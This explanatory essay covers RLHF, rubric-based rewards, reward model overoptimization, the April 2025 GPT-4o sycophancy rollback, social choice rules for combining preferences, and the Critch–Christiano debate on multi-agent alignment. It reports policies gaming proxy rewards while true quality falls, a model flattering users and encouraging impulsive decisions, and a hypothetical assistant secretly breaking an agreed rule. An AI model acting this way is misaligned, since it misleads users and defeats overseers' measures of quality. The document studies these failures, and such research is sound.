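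No such check exists for a holiday itinerary. For open-ended tasks like this, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria, and have another language model judge whether an answer meets each one. A rubric for the Lisbon trip might give three points for staying within budget, two for avoiding dawn departures and one for explaining the choice of neighbourhood. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that the answer either meets or fails. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the practice has roots in Constitutional AI, which trained a model against a fixed set of written principles.

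AI judges are cheap, but their judgments differ from people's in some ways. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With a simple prompt, however, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers had to ask it to consider concision as well.

Two technical reports from Chinese developers describe ways of combining these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from StepFun, describes automatic checks for logic and code, and a rubric-based judge for research reports. For tasks without a checkable answer, a judge compares each response with a fixed reference, and overly long responses lose points. StepFun trained that judge on selected pairs of answers labelled by preference. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of learned reward model.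 It also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, so that the system does not learn only from machine-written text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from OpenAI, also describes a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them.

In some of these systems, human comparisons therefore affect the policy less directly. People may judge a sample of answers, and their judgments are used to train a judge or a rubric writer, which then helps score far more answers than people could read. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, a model learns to write a new rubric for each research question. It is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above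 the one they rejected. Other rewards are based on the rubric's format and quality, but only this one is tied directly to human comparisons. An error in those comparisons, or in what the model learns from them, can affect the score of every report graded with the rubric.

### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these scores are approximations. InstructGPT's reward models predicted only about 72% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from, partly because labellers disagreed with one another. A model with that accuracy can still distinguish most good answers from most bad ones, but a policy trained to maximise the scores tends to produce answers that the model overrates, because these are likely to be among the highest-scoring.

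Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the judge instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on most of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

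One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. The researchers had chosen the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

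Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality. Quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the proxy was wrong in some more systematic way. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best answers, because optimisation moves the policy towards those answers.

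Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect in these experiments as stopping the training early. For any given amount of drift, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score, though Gao and colleagues caution that the result might differ in other settings.

More recent work suggests that collecting more comparisons brings slow returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved, for a simplified model, that the possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

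√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If the comparisons are the limiting factor, going from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Allowing the policy to drift further than the comparisons support adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large reward model again stood in for people. Aouad and colleagues also point to earlier research that found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, so removing the explicit reward model does not remove the problem.

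A policy trained against a rubric can also keep raising its score while its answers get worse. In one run that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports, a policy trained on medical questions improved on both its training judge's score and a separate, more trusted score until about step 240. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the judge's score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that the policy is not always optimising against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, and lists combining several reward models as another defence. All of these remedies assume that someone has a better measure of quality to check against.

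### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

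OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

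Gao and colleagues measured a different failure, in which proxies made mistakes about the gold score and more comparisons reduced them. Here, even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would have favoured flattery if people tend to reward it. There is evidence that they do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human comparisons, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views.

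A slight preference for agreeable answers in the comparisons can make the trained model much more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such a bias passes into the reward and then grows in the policy. Roughly, training makes a model more agreeable when, among the answers it already gives, those that endorse the user's view earn a higher average reward. Suppose people prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one 55% of the time, and the starting model gives the two equally often. By the formulas above, the reward gap is only about 0.2. With β at 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the trained policy gives the agreeable answer about 88% of the time.

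A thumbs-up also records only what the user thinks at that moment. Our traveller might approve an itinerary because the assistant praised her sense of adventure, then regret it when she has to leave for the airport at five in the morning. By then her approval would already be in the training data. OpenAI attributed its mistake partly to neglecting how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which a rating of a single answer can't capture.

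### What one user gets

RLHF has solved a good part of the problem of getting an AI system to follow one person's instructions. If a traveller asks for a direct flight after eight in the morning for less than £200, a chatbot trained this way is much more likely to look for one than a model trained only to predict text. Nobody had to write a general rule for what counts as following a request, because labellers could recognise it when they saw it.

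The method has been much less useful for learning what this particular traveller wants. The standard reward model gives a score r(x, y) that depends on the prompt and the answer, with no term for who is asking. Two people who type "Book me something sensible to Lisbon in March" get answers from a policy trained on the same idea of "sensible", which comes from labellers who have met neither of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may misunderstand what the writer of a prompt intended. The labellers also followed the developer's priorities, which changed. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

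A developer could fit a reward model to one person's comparisons, but that person would probably tire before making enough of them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A developer who started from a model of what most people like might need far fewer. Teaching the backflip took only 900 comparisons, but it was a single behaviour that the judges had clearly in mind.

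Standard RLHF also lacks the uncertainty that gives a machine in an assistance game a reason to ask questions. The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, with no measure of confidence. Christiano and colleagues did use disagreement among several reward models to decide which clips people should compare, but they called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. InstructGPT's training ended each exchange after one answer, so a clarifying question could be rewarded only through the score the reward model gave it, not for leading to a better booking later. Training on longer conversations could change that if the reward reflects how the trip turned out.

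A user can correct the system by telling it what she wants, and some chatbots store what she tells them. For anything she leaves out, the system falls back on the same default behaviour it uses for everyone else. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default could not capture every preference.

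## The case for combining several people's preferences by an explicit rule

When people want different things from a shared assistant, its behaviour will suit some of them better than others. The developer can let training determine whom it suits, or can choose a rule for combining their preferences and tell people what it is. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing the rule openly and drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

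Combining preferences by an explicit rule would still rely heavily on preference learning. In one proposal, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate each answer. The developer then simulates the ratings of a representative sample of everyone affected, combines them by a stated formula, and trains the assistant on the result. In a simpler version, a jury ranks the candidate answers and the developer merges the rankings before fitting the reward model. Either way, someone has to specify whose preferences count and how to combine them.

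Conitzer and colleagues expect that combining several people's preferences by an explicit rule will make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and will catch factual errors that a narrower group would miss. They do not recommend any one rule, and the choice matters because reasonable rules can give different results.

### A family that cannot settle on a holiday

Suppose the traveller's family shares an assistant that has learned all their rankings perfectly:

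| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Lisbon | Oslo | Home |
| Husband | Oslo | Home | Lisbon |
| Daughter | Home | Lisbon | Oslo |

Two of the three family members prefer Lisbon to Oslo, two prefer Oslo to staying at home, and two prefer staying at home to Lisbon. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent, so whatever the assistant chooses, a majority would prefer something else. Asking the family to compare the options again wouldn't help, because the assistant already knows every answer.

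Under majority rule, an option wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Social choice theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, but this family's preferences don't produce one.

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Lisbon gets two points from the traveller, none from her husband and one from their daughter, for a total of three. Oslo and home also get three points each, so the three options tie.

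A maximal lottery gives each option a probability instead of choosing one outright. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(a) q(b) M(a, b) ≥ 0

where the sum covers every pair of options. In other words, no other lottery beats it on average. A coin toss between Lisbon and Oslo fails this test against simply going to Lisbon: it ties if the coin picks Lisbon and loses by one vote if it picks Oslo. The only maximal lottery here gives each option a one-in-three chance. That is even-handed, though if the draw sends the family to Oslo, two of them will still wish they were in Lisbon. Randomising makes more sense for a chatbot, which answers similar questions many times and already varies its wording.

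The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue wins under majority rule and receives all the probability in the maximal lottery. Red wins under Borda count, by 7 points to 6, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe Borda count as favouring a broadly acceptable option over one backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that this tends to reward bland answers.

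Conitzer and colleagues give a starker example, in which 23 voters rank three options. Borda count, instant runoff (which eliminates the option with the fewest first places) and ranked pairs (which breaks a cycle at its narrowest majority) each produce a different winner from the same rankings.

### Arrow's theorem and its use against RLHF

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. First, the rule has to work whatever rankings people have. Second, it has to produce a consistent ranking for the group, so that if Lisbon is above Oslo and Oslo is above home, Lisbon is above home. Third, if everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ordering of two options to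 depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the family found. Borda count fails the fourth, because if someone removes green from the list of colours, blue beats red by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to the people whose comparisons train a chatbot. Even if they perfectly represent its users, Mishra argues, there is no unique voting rule by which they could train it democratically. He adds a theorem by Amartya Sen about private matters. In Sen's example, a prude and his neighbour have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy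 it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would sooner read it himself than see it go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, the neighbour reads the book, yet both would prefer the prude to read it. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both people's private choices and their unanimous preferences. (Mishra's own example, about statements on a political party, does not quite produce the conflict, because choosing one of the statements would satisfy both requirements.)

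Mishra concludes from this that a system trained through RLHF can't be aligned with everyone, and that developers should build systems for narrower groups and disclose their voting rules. The recommendation to disclose follows more easily from Arrow's theorem than the recommendation to build narrower systems. If every rule has some defect, people have a reason to want to know which defect they are getting. But the theorem applies to elections too, and most countries still hold them, which suggests that a voting rule can be worth using despite its defects.

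Conitzer and colleagues respond by relaxing the fourth condition. This is somewhat reasonable, because an option that a person ranks between two others can be a rough sign of how far apart they are. But the result may then depend on which options someone put on the list. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and each diner votes for one option, the Chinese vote splits 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. This is a practical problem for chatbots, whose candidate answers often include several versions of the same thing. Exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can.

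Another reply is that real preferences are less varied than Arrow's first condition allows. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the family were choosing only how many nights to be away, and its members wanted three, five and ten, then five would beat any other number in a majority vote. The guarantee generally fails when options differ in several ways, as most holidays and most chatbot answers do.

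The most important reply is that Arrow's framework uses only rankings. The assistant has the husband's ranking, which puts Lisbon last but does not show whether he would be mildly bored there or miserable.

### Adding up how much people care

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem about groups whose members have preferences over gambles. Suppose each person meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions, and so does the group. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

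W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where c is a constant that makes no difference to the choice. If the group also favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights can all be positive.

Not everyone accepts that a group should treat gambles as an individual does. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum of utilities leaves out the fairness of the procedure. Suppose two children are equally keen to have the last ticket to a show. The sum is the same whether a parent gives the ticket to the elder or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin toss is better.

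Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, even if we accept its conditions. Suppose the assistant has put numbers on the family's preferences, keeping the rankings that produced the cycle. The last three columns give the sum of everyone's utilities, the utility of the worst-off person, and the Nash product, which is everyone's utilities multiplied together.

| | Traveller | Husband | Daughter | Sum | Worst-off | Nash product |
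|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| Oslo | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 192 |
| Home | 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 4 | 160 |

With equal weights, Lisbon has the highest sum, because two people's enjoyment outweighs the husband's misery. Under a rule that protects the worst-off person, the family stays at home. Oslo has the highest Nash product, because multiplication penalises very low numbers but still takes the others into account.

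Each person's scale still has an arbitrary unit and zero, so the assistant could just as well double all the husband's numbers. The sums would then be 21, 27 and 22, and Oslo would win. Doubling his weight in the sum would have the same effect, so the assistant cannot tell from his choices how much weight he should get.

The Nash product avoids this problem, since doubling his numbers doubles all three products, but it depends on where his zero is. If the assistant adds five to each of his numbers, the products become 540, 312 and 360, and Lisbon wins. In bargaining theory, zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree. This definition is workable when the parties can walk away, but it favours whoever has the better fallback. The worst-off rule needs both a common unit and a common zero, because it has to identify who is worst off.

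Designers can impose a common scale. Setting everyone's best option to 1 and worst to 0 assumes that the difference matters equally to everyone, which seems wrong if one person mildly prefers sunshine and another is terrified of flying. Measuring strength of preference by what people would pay gives more influence to the rich. If the assistant asks for ratings, a person who knows the rule has a reason to exaggerate. Each method relies on a judgment about fairness that the preferences do not contain, which is one reason some philosophers would base shared systems on agreed norms instead.

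The choice of rule also affects what data a developer needs. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that one comparison per person is not enough for rules that depend on how evenly benefits are distributed. A population split equally between two strong opposing views can produce the same votes as one in which nobody cares. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

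### A constitution chosen by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested an explicit rule on written principles instead of individual answers (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 proposals.

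The software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

This is essentially a Nash product, with groups in place of people and rates of agreement in place of utilities. For example, a statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475. If the first group were twice as large as the second, 80% of participants would support the statement, but its score would still be well below the researchers' effective cut-off of 0.723. They chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as the one Anthropic already used for its Claude models.

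*Collective Constitutional AI* then compares two models that differed only in which constitution they were trained on. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The models scored almost identically on general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' scores on a rating of harm differed by a barely significant amount, but the paper labels this score inconsistently, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

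Unexpectedly, the public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group on a test that compares a model's answers with American public opinion. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, perhaps because participants had asked for impartiality. A model can apparently follow the public's wishes about how it should behave while giving answers that match public opinion less closely.

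*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores protects a minority that forms its own voting group, but does little for one spread across both groups. If 10% of each group opposes a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores 0.81 and is included.

Participants agreed on most statements, which gives some support to the reply that real preferences vary less than Arrow's theorem allows for. But they were voting on principles, such as that an AI should be respectful, on which it is relatively easy to agree. The harder disagreements come when two popular principles conflict. Huang and colleagues included each principle separately and left such trade-offs to the model, so the public vote did not settle them. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution.

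### Training a model that no rival can beat

Another approach, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), replaces the usual reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to a prompt over another. During training, the current policy and a rival policy each answer a prompt, and the current policy's reward is the predicted probability that its answer is preferred. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any rival. When both sides use such a policy, neither can gain by switching to a different one, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

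Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. They then trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on 2,048 artificial comparisons of colours. In the five-person example, the model trained with their method learned to answer "blue" almost every time. With standard RLHF, which in effect applies something close to Borda count, the model learned to answer "red", but switched to "blue" when the researchers removed green. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with their method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with RLHF settled on a single colour. The experiment shows that the method can work as the theory predicts, but only for a question with three possible answers and invented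 voters.

Maximal lotteries also have a theoretical advantage when a developer wants to maximise average utility but has only people's comparisons between options. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and are very consistent, maximal lotteries come about as close to the best average utility, in the worst case, as any rule using anonymous comparisons can. The proof assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale, so it takes for granted the comparison of utility between people that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

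A more serious drawback is that a maximal lottery can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the first gets all the probability, and a shift of just over one percentage point in opinion would reverse the result. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that the lottery can change sharply with the mix of users, and proposes a version that performs as well as possible under the least favourable of several plausible mixes. This version is more stable, but it does not guarantee the minority any of the probability. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a divided group might do better with several systems, just as diners who disagree can go to different restaurants. This doesn't help when a single decision must apply to everyone.

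Researchers are still working on the training methods. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in one simple approach and tests a more stable alternative on language models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the real alternatives are settings of a model's many parameters, which are hard to vote on. It proposes a representation of them that makes it easier to pursue goals other than maximizing the sum of utilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) supports methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but cautions that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

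### Outcomes that everyone rejects

People who disagree about the best outcome may still agree about some of the worst. Critch and Krueger observe that there is much room for debate about what it would mean for a system to be aligned with all of humanity, but very little about whether a world that humans could not survive would be bad. They therefore suggest that "misalignment" may be easier to define than "alignment" when many people are involved. Similarly, the family disagrees about Lisbon, Oslo and home, but all three members would prefer any of these to losing their deposit and spending the week in an airport. An assistant can rule out plans with that result without comparing anyone's utilities or choosing a voting rule.

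This works only where the agreement already exists. An assistant could not create it by letting each person veto the option they like least. The traveller would rule out staying at home, her husband Lisbon and their daughter Oslo, which would leave the family with no options.

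## The dispute over whether serving one person well is enough

A developer could accept the case for explicit rules and still think they can wait. A machine that can't reliably serve one person is unlikely to do better with a family or a country, so it may seem sensible to solve the simpler problem first. Critch argued in 2020 that working in this order is a poor way to prevent human extinction, his main concern. Several researchers who share that concern replied that he had underestimated how much the simpler problem matters.

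### How one user becomes many

Critch and Krueger call aligning one system with one person the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent machines into society, and they expect more complicated arrangements to go badly without it. But they doubt that single/single delegation would last. According to their multiplicity thesis, once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will soon have incentives to share control of it or to build more like it.

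They describe four ways this could happen. Suppose a small company builds a system that can run a large business by itself. Governments and investors will want a say in how the company uses it, because so much is at stake. The founders may also disagree, since they started work without knowing whether the system would succeed and may never have discussed whether to sell it to an army. Either way, several people have a claim on one system. The company can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen the system work have good reasons to reproduce it. Both lead to many systems with many owners.

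Chatbots have followed this pattern fairly closely. Anthropic, DeepSeek, StepFun and Zhipu AI were all training their own assistants within four years of InstructGPT. But the thesis is only about incentives, so it leaves open how well people would cope with the result.

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people would coordinate by ordinary means, such as treaties, and would not need new technical methods in advance. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The internet's basic protocols are another success, governed by rough consensus in an engineering community with no formal hierarchy.

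Critch and Krueger support the pessimistic view by citing the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour. They attribute the crash to competing investors' trading programs. They also ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution might also accelerate, and people might use their new abilities to seize power. Giving everyone a powerful and obedient AI system could be similarly destabilising.

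Neither precedent settles the matter. The Montreal negotiators had to control only a small family of chemicals, and 14 years is a long time compared with how quickly chatbots spread. The flash crash was frightening, but regulators introduced new trading halts soon afterwards. Critch and Krueger accept that societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but they worry that nobody could learn from a mistake that caused human extinction.

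They therefore adopt a precautionary view, which does not depend on predicting how well people will coordinate. They argue that it is wise to work out the technical problems of many people delegating to many systems before society urgently needs the answers. This view is easy to accept, partly because they don't specify how much effort to take away from the single/single problem.

### When every assistant does its job

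Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in serving one person should help researchers who study groups, but releasing products based on it could still do harm, because each developer will have designed a system for its own customer without accounting for how the systems interact.

In his Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives pollution as an example of how this kind of harm arises. Someone who takes a flight gets the whole benefit of the journey and bears a tiny share of the damage. AI assistants could produce the same result without misunderstanding anybody. Imagine that 100 travellers are going to the same festival, and that each has an assistant that can hold several refundable hotel rooms until the last minute. The extra choice is worth 5 to the traveller, but it makes rooms scarcer, which costs each of the 100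 travellers 0.1. If every assistant does this, each traveller ends up with

5 − (100 × 0.1) = −5

Everyone would be better off, at 0, if no assistant held spare rooms. But if one assistant stops while the others continue, its user gets −9.9 instead of −5. An assistant that has a perfect model of its user's preferences and acts only on them will therefore keep holding the rooms.

Critch expects the most dangerous failures to be ones for which nobody in particular is responsible. He compares them to a large medical bill that nobody wanted, which a patient receives because the doctor's office, the insurer and the patient each failed to check that the insurance covered the visit. He thinks public anger will push a company to fix a failure that is clearly its fault, but responsibility is much harder to assign when a failure arises between companies, industries or countries.

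### One out of ten for preference learning

Critch turned these arguments into advice in his 2020 survey of research areas. He scored each area for its helpfulness to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. He also estimated how neglected each area was and how neglected it would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective, and they include:

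| Research area | Simplest arrangement it applies to | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Computational social choice is the study of how algorithms can model and carry out group decisions, including the aggregation rules a shared assistant might use. Critch's scores do not simply rise with the number of people involved. Interpretability, which aims to make a system's reasoning understandable, can help a single user, but Critch values it mostly because institutions that rely on AI might otherwise not understand one another well enough to cooperate.

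Critch gave preference learning the low score for two reasons. First, companies will pay for it anyway, because they need to know what customers want in order to sell to them. In the interview, he describes Netflix's competition to improve its film recommendations as an alignment problem. Second, progress in getting systems to do what users want leads companies to deploy powerful ones sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He still saw some value in studying the subject, because a machine that respects people's wish to survive probably has to understand what they want. He gave it 4 out of 10 for what it teaches researchers.

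His case for computational social choice rests on what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures for technology to have some effect or avoid one. People might demand, for example, that a shared assistant treat its users fairly. If the necessary methods are ten years away, a company can plausibly claim that nobody could meet the demand. That claim is less plausible if the methods are one year away, and even less so if researchers have already published them. Technical work can therefore make a law or professional standard politically possible.

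Critch acknowledged that current methods in the field were far from adequate. But he expected events in an economy full of obedient AI systems to move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account. He also opposed leaving the design of those algorithms to future AI systems, because people who haven't thought hard about group decisions would struggle to judge whether a machine's answer is reasonable.

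The researcher Daniel Filan, commenting on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), objected that many governance demands are bad. For example, established companies sometimes capture their regulators and obtain rules that mainly keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. Filan's objection weakens Critch's argument a little, because a method that makes good regulation easier may do the same for bad regulation.

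### Preventing what nobody wants

The most direct reply came from Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper reporting experiments in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Christiano thought it plausible that AI systems would end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be disastrous if they were much more competent than people. Giving developers better control over what their systems try to do would reduce this risk directly, because the systems would be more likely to try to do what the developers want.

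This argument avoids the difficulties of combining preferences, because nobody disagrees about such outcomes. The developer only has to keep the system from causing them, a problem that exists even with one user. Critch's best response is that companies will solve this problem for their own reasons, so extra research adds little.

A commenter called Nisan doubted that they would. Nisan expected companies to release products with "slipshod" alignment, because a product could pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but still be dangerous. Nisan also applied Critch's theory to preference learning, arguing that better methods for aligning a system with its user could strengthen a demand that companies not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. If published methods help make demands for fairness achievable, they would presumably help with this demand too.

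Christiano also questioned Critch's claim that progress mostly brings deployment forward. They were discussing robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. Critch had rated robustness 1 out of 10 too, for much the same reasons as preference learning. In his model, a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so faster progress changes the release date but not the quality. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together.

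Suppose, for illustration, that a system's reliability improves by 2 points a year and its speed by 1 point a year, both starting from zero. Under a fixed requirement of 8 points of reliability, the company releases the system after four years. Under a combined requirement of 12 points, it also releases after four years, with 8 for reliability and 4 for speed. If better research raises the growth in reliability to 3 points a year, the fixed requirement is met after two years and eight months, with reliability still at 8. The combined requirement is met after three years, with reliability at 9 and speed at 3. Both models imply an earlier release, as Critch feared, but in Christiano's, which uses the combined requirement, the public also gets a more reliable system.

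Critch replied that reliability matters so much in deployment decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on this claim about how companies behave. The importance of reliability probably varies with the kind of fault, since a company can more easily overlook a chatbot's flattery than a car's failure to brake.

### Using aligned assistants to repair institutions

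Another reply is that groups do pose further problems, but well-aligned assistants would help people solve them. Christiano pointed out that a method for aligning a system with an individual could also serve an organisation, so people could go on forming firms and governments as they do now, with AI working for them. Systems that represent individuals could also take part in markets and democracies, and might help people negotiate and draft agreements. Critch had warned that using aligned AI to govern other powerful technologies would come close to taking over the world in order to make it safer. Christiano answered that helping people reach agreements is nothing like that.

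In the festival example, the 100 assistants could negotiate a rule against holding spare rooms, and every traveller would gain 5 compared with the free-for-all. Better alignment makes that negotiation easier, but the rule still needs enforcement, because any assistant that secretly breaks it gains 4.9 for its user. If she cares only about her room, a perfectly aligned assistant will help write the rule and then break it unless someone can detect the breach.

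Christiano thought that improving institutions to prepare for the changes AI will bring was one of the most important things anyone could do. He also wanted research to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He disagreed with Critch about who should do this work, since he thought that much of it would not look like AI research and that computer scientists were not the best people for it. This seems right for courts and legislatures, but it is less convincing for a company that has to choose a formula for combining its users' ratings, because that is a technical decision whether or not anyone treats it as political.

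Nisan suggested that single/single alignment might be a prerequisite for some social-choice solutions. A developer who knows how to build a system that does what one person wants could then build one that helps two people draw up a contract, within limits a third person has set. If the system only roughly understands what each person wants, the contract may satisfy neither. Similarly, a voting rule such as the Borda count can only combine the rankings it receives, so an error in learning a person's ranking becomes an error in the group's decision.

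Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended preference learning as a way to meet the public demands that Critch wanted to encourage. Shah expected most of these to take the form "make your AI systems satisfy property P", where P is a vague phrase such as "fairness". Engineers can't train a system on the phrase alone, but people can judge which examples of behaviour satisfy it, and preference-learning methods can turn those judgments into a training signal. Work on robustness would then help the system keep satisfying P in new situations. Shah thought that, within a decade, this approach could ensure that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

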